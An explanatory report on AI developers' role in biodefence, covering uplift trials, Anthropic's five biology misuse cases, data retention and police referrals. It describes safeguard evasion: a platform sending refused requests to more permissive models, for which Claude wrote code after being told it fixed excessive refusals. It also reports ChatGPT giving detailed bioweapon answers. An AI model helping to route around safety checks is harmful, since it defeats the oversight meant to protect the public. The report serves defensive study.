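# How AI Developers Can Support Biodefence: Sharing Information, Reporting Incidents and Giving Researchers Access

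## What biodefence is and what AI developers can add to it

Biodefence is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats. These threats include natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and they can harm people, crops, livestock or wild ecosystems. OpenAI's plan *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) uses the same broad definition. Most institutions that do this work are older than modern AI. AI developers, the companies and laboratories that build AI models and decide how to release them, joined them recently, after their models became good enough at biology to help researchers and possibly also people who want to cause an outbreak.

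### Who defends against biological threats

Public-health agencies watch for disease. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gathers reports from clinics and hospitals, and sampling a town's wastewater can reveal an infection that doctors have not yet noticed. Police and intelligence services look for people and governments who intend harm. This is harder in biology than in most fields because state weapons programmes are unusually secret and research towards a vaccine can look much like research towards a weapon, according to *Biosecurity 2026*, a summary of a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

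National laboratories do scientific research. Livermore, for example, combines supercomputing, simulation and laboratory tests to design and assess medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. Vaccine funders pay for these products before a market for them exists. One funder, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. DNA makers, which sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories, can refuse dangerous orders. Non-profit biosecurity bodies such as SecureBio and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) do research, test AI models and push for better rules. Two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, have recently joined the field.

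The Livermore participants noted that the US government had stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House office that coordinated them, and had left the World Health Organization. A company with something to report may therefore find fewer people whose job is to receive such reports.

### One threat, from idea to response

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with the product to describe its risks and tests, lists five stages in making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the biological agent), formulation (preparing it for use) and release.

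At first, a would-be attacker has only an idea, which he explores by reading and asking an AI model questions. Unless he confides in someone or posts a threat online, the police have no reason to know that he exists. In the design stage, he chooses what to attempt and works out a plan, still on a screen. Public-health agencies and DNA makers see none of this, but the AI model's developer might.

A would-be attacker then needs materials, and for the first time he has to deal with strangers who can refuse him. A DNA maker can check what he has ordered and who he is, a practice called DNA synthesis screening. But the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* notes that US rules improve screening for federally funded research without binding every private DNA maker. If one careful firm refuses his order, another may still fill it.

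A would-be attacker's laboratory work takes time, and much of it fails. Meanwhile, a colleague, a safety officer or a landlord may notice something odd and call the police, who can ask scientists at a national laboratory to help identify what they have found. If the attacker does release a pathogen, doctors and wastewater monitors have to spot the outbreak. The Belfer Center judges that public-health systems often do so only after the disease has begun to spread. Intelligence services then try to establish who was responsible, while vaccine funders and manufacturers race to produce a countermeasure.

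A lone novice trying to make a biological weapon is easiest to stop near the beginning, which is where the established defenders see least. An AI developer can fill some of that gap, but it can't see a person who never uses an AI model or who runs a freely downloadable one on his own computer. Lone novices are also only one kind of adversary. The Livermore participants, drawing on published US assessments, judged that four governments (Russia, China, North Korea and Iran) could almost certainly make biological weapons if they chose to, and that almost no terrorist groups want to use them. Scientists in a state programme already have laboratories and suppliers, so the stages that would expose a novice may not expose them.

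### Sight, knowledge and control

The three things a developer can add to biodefence are its view of how people actually use its models, its knowledge of what those models can do, and its control over who may use them.

AI developers can learn about possible threats from the requests their models receive. People often tell AI models in detail what they are working on, so an investigator who reads a suspicious series of requests can learn things that no inspection would turn up. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a report on threat intelligence (findings about who is trying to cause harm, how, and with what tools) that AI providers will gain a view of real use "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". The report describes five cases, all involving working scientists rather than lone amateurs.

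An AI developer can see a request without knowing its purpose, because much biology is dual-use research, meaning that its results can serve both protection and harm. A study of why some garden slugs survive slug bait helps gardeners choose a better bait, but it would equally help someone breed slugs that no bait could kill, and both readers would ask much the same questions. Sometimes even the researcher does not know the purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. For the same reason, the company treats an open declaration of bad intent mainly as a sign of an unsophisticated user.

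Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and they can test a version without the usual refusals, whereas a health ministry with an ordinary account can use only the version with safeguards. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, OpenAI gave seven outside experts three to five hours each with a version that lacked those refusals, and SecureBio ran its own tests. Defenders could use results like these to learn which tasks have become easier for an adversary and which remain hard.

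When developers describe a weakness or a misuse attempt, which is a user's effort to get dangerous help, successful or not, they risk informing adversaries as well as defenders. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads. For example, an accurate list of the houses on a street whose back doors do not lock is useful to the owners, but publishing it would also help burglars. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries, biological agents and techniques in its five cases. This protects the public and the scientists concerned, but it also leaves outside readers little with which to check the company's account.

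The first control is a classifier, an automatic filter that flags or blocks requests and answers it scores as dangerous. A filter for questions about poisonous mushrooms would catch the rare poisoner, but also many foragers who want to know what is safe to eat. Loosening it would block fewer foragers but let more poisoners through. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says a block can lead to automated review, then human review, suspension of the account and, in egregious cases, a report to the police. Anthropic has concluded that in highly technical dual-use areas a classifier cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm, because it cannot reliably identify intent. This has led to interest in trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. OpenAI announced one such programme in *Strengthening societal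 resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

Developers also have large gaps in what they can know and do. They cannot search a house, and they usually cannot tell whether a user has a laboratory. "Biology is physical", as OpenAI put it in its biodefence plan, and progress depends on materials, factories and clinics that AI companies do not run. A developer's information protects people only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

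### Why the question became practical

Developers try to measure a risk called uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. For example, a study of uplift in baking could ask eighty people who have never baked to make a loaf of bread, giving half of them the internet and the other half the internet and an AI model. The uplift would be the difference in the number of edible loaves between the two groups. Both groups get the internet because a model adds no danger by repeating what people can already find with a search engine.

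In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. A model at that level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create a biological or chemical threat. On 17 July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology.

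OpenAI did so without definitive evidence that the model had crossed the line, and the test results were mixed. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, the models OpenAI tested beat the 63% score of an 80th-percentile PhD-level expert, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Every model scored below the median expert at fixing faulty laboratory procedures. The outside experts expected graduate students and researchers moving between disciplines to gain the most. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's errors could set back even semi-experienced people by months. OpenAI acted anyway because a series of improvements that each looked minor could together carry a model over the threshold. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision as an example for other developers. By August 2026, OpenAI was applying the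 High classification in an update that also reached free users.

Anthropic moved in the same direction when it switched on stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a decision it called precautionary. In September 2026 it wrote that its 2025 models had tested well below the point at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research, but that for current models "we cannot make that same assurance". OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, while the assurance that Anthropic withdrew concerned skilled users. Both companies expressed a loss of confidence in these statements, but neither reported an attack, and Anthropic said explicitly that its cases were not evidence of imminent threats to which Claude was contributing.

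People outside the companies are now concerned too. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years.

### How far laboratory work still limits misuse

The main disagreement is about how much the difficulty of physical laboratory work still protects against misuse. Part of laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down or teach, like judging by feel when dough has been kneaded enough. If novices fail because they lack this knowledge, even a model that answers every question correctly may not help them much.

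Most of the Livermore participants who discussed terrorism thought that a usable weapon will probably remain too difficult for individuals and small groups even with AI, because an attacker must also solve storage, transport and delivery. Yet Buchanan and colleagues also list among their main conclusions that technical barriers "seem low" and that the near absence of biological attacks has no good explanation. These judgements are hard to reconcile. If the barriers are low, some of the safety of past decades came from a lack of intent rather than from the difficulty of laboratory work.

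The best direct evidence is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had internet access, and the other also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

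That is close to no effect on the most important outcome, but only nine people finished, too few for the trial to detect a modest effect. The group with AI did get further: for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

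Results from written and computer-based tasks look very different from those of hands-on work. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of work done entirely on a computer, found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's often-quoted figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it somewhat overstates the change in accuracy. One possible explanation for the contrast is that most of the advantage from AI is lost when a task requires hands-on skill.

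Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, dispute that reading. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task that began with planning on a computer. The original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly and that only 12 of them then succeeded at the bench. They found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench for people with workable plans may therefore have been as high as 41%, and bad advice from the models explains part of the failure. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% is an upper estimate because those who planned badly might have failed at the bench even with a workable plan, and people who plan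 well may simply be more able.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, challenge the idea on different grounds. They argue that the phrase “tacit knowledge” lumps together manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks, and the expert judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. Their conclusion depends on the premise that the simplest route to harm needs only the basic skills, which is difficult to test in public because describing the route would create an information hazard.

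A trial of novices also doesn't measure how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and OpenAI's outside experts expected the same in 2025. Automation could also change how much AI helps. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments, so the person asking needs less skill. People still built and stocked that laboratory and intervened when equipment failed, and its creators did not test whether novices could do anything dangerous with it.

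Repeating the 2025 trial with current models would resolve much of the uncertainty about their uplift. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much work developers still have to do. The company's own small uplift trial involved no laboratory work, and its laboratory trials are at an early stage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The uplift from the mid-2025 models was well below fivefold, even at the top of the plausible range.

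The answer affects where defenders should look. If most novices still fail at laboratory work, DNA makers and the police have time to notice them. If fewer fail, more depends on noticing them at the idea and design stages, when an AI developer may be the only outsider who sees anything.

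## How a developer detects and investigates biological misuse

No AI company's staff could read every conversation about biology, so software screens them first and people review those that look unusual enough to investigate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September, is the fullest public account of this process. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its biology chapter describes five cases, chosen because they were notable rather than typical. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

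### From a blocked request to a ban

Anthropic runs a real-time classifier on its more capable models but not on its weaker ones. In its February 2026 risk report, it listed Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 among the models that rely instead on usage rules and on training to refuse harmful requests. It reasoned that these models would add little to the risk of a catastrophe even if attackers had full access to them. The company also pays outside firms to search criminal markets for leaked access keys and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), so some leads can come from outside its own systems.

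In May 2026 the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry and which can cause severe pain for months, so that it would spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Biologists call this gain-of-function research, and it can contribute to vaccines as well as to weapons. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, Anthropic investigated further because the applicants, who appeared to be civilians, planned to do this kind of research at a military research institute.

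At this stage an investigator compares what a user writes with information about the account. In other cases Anthropic noticed a randomly generated email address, logins through rented servers in the United States by someone who was evidently elsewhere, and proxies (relay computers that hide a user's location) that a banned "account farm" had also used. Many innocent people hide their location, so these signals justify little more than a closer look. Investigators also consider the institution, who funds it, and what is publicly known about its country's record on weapons treaties.

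The next step is to read the conversations and link related accounts. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which apply to its strongest models, staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers may read them if an automated system flags something, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

The investigators found that the chikungunya request would normally have gone through a platform built to give scientists covert access to US AI models. The platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. It sent their traffic through US infrastructure and used a zero-data-retention service, under which the developer does not store requests or answers. But the platform's programmers used Claude outside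 that service, through resold and fake accounts. On those accounts, they discussed the academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked. They had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told government authorities and the other affected AI laboratories. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partner companies with zero data retention. The operator also changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya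 research, and Anthropic inferred from them that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

The ban therefore delayed the operator by only a few days, and the operator took the most sensitive questions to places where Anthropic could not see them. The physician Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company did not disclose which other model received the refused requests or whether it answered them. Only that model's developer could find out, which is a good reason to tell other laboratories about the case.

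For the remaining four cases, Anthropic said only that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Telling the police about a particular user is a separate decision with its own thresholds. Anthropic also wrote that it had used its findings from all five cases to improve its safeguards, its enforcement against banned accounts and its threat intelligence. It did not describe the changes in detail, and a full description would have helped the next operator.

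### What the classifier let through

The classifier played a smaller part in the other cases. In one, a researcher was studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude from a region that Anthropic does not serve, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic considers this a partial success because, it says, the classifier on its stronger models had confined the researcher to weaker ones. The researcher's move to Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 fits that explanation, but the company describes no blocked attempts on a stronger model.

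Anthropic judged that Claude's help in this case was limited and mainly clerical, but its list of what Claude did includes planning studies and prioritising experiments, which few scientists would call clerical. Although the research plan was at a very early stage, data the researcher shared suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus.

A trial in the February risk report gives some idea of the gap between the weaker and stronger models. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked them. Those with only the internet scored 25%, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with the more capable Opus 4 scored 63%, though everyone in the Opus 4 group made critical errors. Anthropic acknowledged that such tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks and cannot reproduce a project lasting months.

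A two-day planning exercise is also a poor guide to how much a model helps a working virologist. Anthropic based its estimate in the bird flu case on its staff's reading of the exchanges and their knowledge of the two models. Outside reviewers noticed a similar reliance on judgement in Anthropic's assessment of a much stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, they agreed that the model was unlikely to replace the specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon, but they thought the finding relied too heavily on the subjective views of a few experts.

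In one case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory studying orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The applicant, a trained scientist, wanted to find out which viral genes disable the body's defences, and proposed to show that removing one of them weakens the virus. The classifier did not block this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, even though the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to strengthen one. Anthropic gives no estimate of uplift, but a draft this complete is substantial help by ordinary standards.

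Misuse is harder to detect when it happens quickly. In February, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make progress towards a weapon, and it designed its defences around that assumption. A long series of requests gives investigators time to notice a pattern. But a scientist who already has a laboratory and wants only a good draft may finish before anyone has looked at the account.

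The last two cases concerned molecules that do not spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom components from several groups of animals, and then a system to optimise them. The stated goal was new medicines, including painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the components act on targets involved in paralysis. Another researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme. This researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and of viral proteins vague.

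The classifier let most of the work in both cases through, as Anthropic had designed it to. It is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these were skilled researchers working on novel compounds. Cases like these led Anthropic to favour trusted access for its most advanced biological capabilities.

Anthropic closed the venom and toxin accounts in May 2026 because their owners had evaded its regional restrictions, so it did not have to decide what the scientists intended. It is unclear what the company would have done about the same work from a permitted country, where its stated reason for the bans would not have applied.

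The classifier stopped the chikungunya application, but in the other four cases Claude gave the help first and Anthropic closed the accounts later. Headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) could easily give the impression that the safeguards had stopped all five in advance. None of the five cases involved the company's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos series. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of dual-use biology.

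### Whether the cases point to weapons work

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company does not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", though he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* also quotes two former US officials who reviewed the report before its release and were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying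 to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the evidence cannot support such a reading. He told Gounder that it is impossible to tell from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health there, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement is not suspicious in itself either, since the US military also pays for research on infections that might affect its troops. Koblentz's point about pathogens fits the chikungunya and bird flu cases better than the venom and toxin cases, but the latter also had medical uses.

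The disguised connections are harder to interpret. Koblentz accepts that wanting secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but adds that scientists might simply want the best tools for their research and careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting round a geographic block to get the help that American and European colleagues already have.

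In a country where Claude is blocked, an innocent virologist and a weapons scientist would both have to hide their location to use it, so hiding it does little to distinguish them. The request for vague descriptions in the toxin case is more suspicious, because nobody needs to disguise a toxin's name to get past a regional block. Even so, a scientist might be vague to protect unpublished results, or because a national programme treats all its work as confidential.

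Weber's conclusion seems to depend heavily on what he already believes about the governments concerned. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons and that their researchers should therefore not have these models. This argument for caution about access could be right even if all five projects were innocent. Weber also describes the people in these cases as weapons developers, but his argument does not show that they were.

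Anthropic's wider search also suggests that a scientist's affiliation is weak evidence of misuse. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say how many had such potential. Even if "most" means a bare majority, no more than about 17 did, and dual-use potential falls far short of a weapons project. A rule that treated every scientist at such an institution as a suspect would be wrong in most cases.

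David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative takes a position between Weber's and Koblentz's. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he praises Anthropic's transparency and warns against either dismissing the findings or overreacting to them. He also writes that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI. That is plainly true of the hacking and fraud cases in the same report, but the biology cases show only that scientists broke Anthropic's access rules to do research that could be misused.

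Koblentz said that before drawing a stronger conclusion he would want to know about the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the source of the money, and any other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A developer can sometimes learn the first few of these from an account, because people paste their grant applications and progress reports into it. Evidence of an active programme is more likely to come from an intelligence service, so neither the developer nor the service can make the judgement well alone.

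### Requests that nobody stores

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time will miss misuse that is apparent only across several exchanges. Similarly, a bank clerk sees nothing strange in a single cash deposit of $9,000, but an auditor with the month's records may notice that the same customer has made one every day. Under zero data retention, the classifier still checks each request, but the developer keeps no record of the exchanges, so nobody can go back later to look for a pattern.

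Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this service, because they hold information that they may not leave with a supplier, but it also suits people with something to hide. In the chikungunya case, the scientists' requests went through a service that stored nothing, and Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it did about the platform from the platform's programmers, who also used Claude outside that service. If the programmers had been as careful as the scientists, the investigation might have ended with one blocked grant application.

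Anthropic changed its storage policy quickly during 2026. In February it said it had given less priority to reviewing past traffic for jailbreaks because the results had not been useful enough to act on. By early April, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had completed an internal report on how different storage rules could improve its safeguards. From 9 June it required 30 days' storage of requests and answers for its strongest models, even for business customers who previously had zero data retention.

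That requirement applies only to the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, all from the Fable and Mythos series. The people in the biology cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which eligible customers can still use without storage. The new requirement would therefore not have exposed the virologists' conversations.

Business customers objected to the rule, and OpenAI offered them an alternative. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide whether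 to act against an account. The customer can choose to send more information.

Anthropic then moved in the same direction. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that eligible customers can avoid the 30-day retention period, which remains the default. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the records would be kept in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems would search them for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities, and would send any alerts to the customer. The system was in public beta by late November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The alerts contain no requests or answers, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

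These arrangements should work well for a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. They are weaker when the customer itself is responsible. A company that secretly resells access to scientists in blocked countries has no reason to act on an alert about one of those scientists. Anthropic offers its system only to eligible organisations, so such a company would first have to pass as a legitimate business or hide behind one. The chikungunya platform's users had done something similar by going through partners with zero data retention.

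With OpenAI's signal, the developer would at least know that something was wrong. But a health ministry cannot learn what someone was working on from an alert that gives only a category and a severity. Anthropic argued in its September report that scientists sometimes disclose secrets that are valuable for defence, and gave the toxin researcher's progress reports as its example. A developer that cannot read the conversation loses that information, even if it closes the account.

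### Accounts that belong to someone else

Resold access causes a different problem, because the account holder is not the person asking. The account behind the poxvirus application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. An investigator who treated them as one person would see a confusing mix of interests. Checking the reseller's institution would reveal nothing about the scientist's, and banning the reseller would not stop the scientist from buying access from another.

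Banned users can find plenty of replacement accounts. In a chapter on companies that copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, Anthropic describes resellers who open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba had used, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. But shared infrastructure can also help investigators. Anthropic linked the poxvirus account to a banned account farm because both had used the same proxies.

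Some people may not know that they are using a resold model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Anthropic has not connected this to any of the biology cases, but it is a reason to be careful about treating a disguised connection as a sign of guilt, since the user may have had no part in disguising it.

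### What to publish about a case

Anthropic disclosed much more about hackers than about biologists. In the same report, it published web domains, network addresses and online aliases from its hacking and fraud cases, and it named the companies it accused of copying its models. Other firms can use a network address to block an attacker the same day. A virologist's name has no comparable use for the public, and a false accusation of weapons work would be very hard to take back.

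The company said it withheld the names of the scientists and their laboratories because identifying them could expose them to harm. Volz reports that uncertainty about the scientists' aims was also part of the reason.

Anthropic wrote that it was also withholding the identities of the specific biological agents, but it named chikungunya and described the bird flu virus quite closely. It identified other agents only by family or type. It seems to have wanted readers to understand why a case had worried it. How much detail to give is a matter of judgement, and a virologist will learn more from the same paragraph than a journalist will.

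Without the names, outsiders cannot look up a researcher's publications or an institute's funding, so they cannot settle the disagreement between Weber and Koblentz from the published evidence. Readers also depend on Anthropic's choice of cases and its estimates of how much Claude helped. ABC News notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that the report appeared two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. The company's interests at the time make independent checking more valuable, though they do not make the account wrong.

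Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching the attempts and for publishing them, but regretted that both were voluntary. As Gounder observes, no US law required the company to build its classifier or issue the report, so another developer with the same evidence could have chosen not to disclose it. Publishing the general pattern while giving the names privately to a government is a reasonable compromise when intent is unclear. Officials are then responsible for the checks that Koblentz describes, and can compare the names with what they already know.

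## When a developer reports a user to the authorities

A developer can close a user's account without warning anyone else that the user may be dangerous. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had closed many accounts over biological weapons and poisons without telling any authority. According to CybersecAsia's summary of the investigation, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use such weapons, and some had received detailed answers. OpenAI's own staff thought a high-school biology student could have followed them, and experts who later read the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". No US federal law required OpenAI to report the users.

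OpenAI replied that it does report credible threats of real-world harm. This is consistent with the Journal's account, because someone who asks for a poison recipe without mentioning a victim breaks OpenAI's rules but may not meet its standard for calling the police. The hundreds of users probably included novelists, bored teenagers and people testing the filter, and perhaps a few who intended harm.

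The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Journal, adds that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, and that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, because they did not want to block health researchers. That worry is reasonable when deciding what a model should answer, but it matters much less when deciding whom to report. A company can answer health researchers' questions freely and still tell the police about the rare user who seems to want to poison someone.

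### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Classifiers and other automated systems first flag a conversation. Trained reviewers then read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further, assessing the risk against structured criteria and taking advice from mental-health and behavioural experts.

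In biology, OpenAI also grades the content of requests by how dangerous an answer would be. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* compares the system to a traffic light. Red covers requests that directly seek help with biological weapons and have no legitimate purpose, yellow covers information that could serve either science or harm, and green covers basic explanations. The grade doesn't show intent, so a reviewer has to read the rest of the account to tell whether a red request came from a curious teenager or someone planning an attack.

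A report may pass through several agencies before it reaches a police officer who can act on it. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's questions without ChatGPT's answers.

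In a biological case the answers would matter even more, because a scientist at a national laboratory could use them to judge whether the user had learned anything that works. They would also be the most dangerous part of the file. A developer could send the full exchange only to specialists, such as the FBI's weapons-of-mass-destruction staff, and give the local police a plain summary. The summary should cover who the user seems to be, whether the user has mentioned a laboratory or materials, and what the company does not know.

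If a user may be working for their own government, as some of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases may have been, the local police are the wrong recipients for a report. A foreign intelligence service would have more use for the report, although it could rarely arrest anyone.

### Tumbler Ridge and the "imminent and credible" threshold

The best-known test of OpenAI's reporting threshold involved a shooting rather than a biological threat. In June 2025 the company's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, according to SOFX's *OpenAI Leadership Overruled Staff Warnings to Report School Shooter to Police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the Canadian police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people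 and injured dozens more before taking her own life.

Two weeks later OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the account. She also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months earlier, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked for the exact date of the change. The date matters because accounts assessed under the old rules could be referred under the new ones only if someone reviewed them again.

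The ban had not kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds for automated flags. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. According to Rijo, the company disclosed on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It did not say which countries received the referrals, how many involved weapons of any kind or how many led to an arrest.

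Victims' families and the province have sued, claiming that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the claim is true, the fault lay more with who made the final decision on applying the threshold than with how the threshold was worded.

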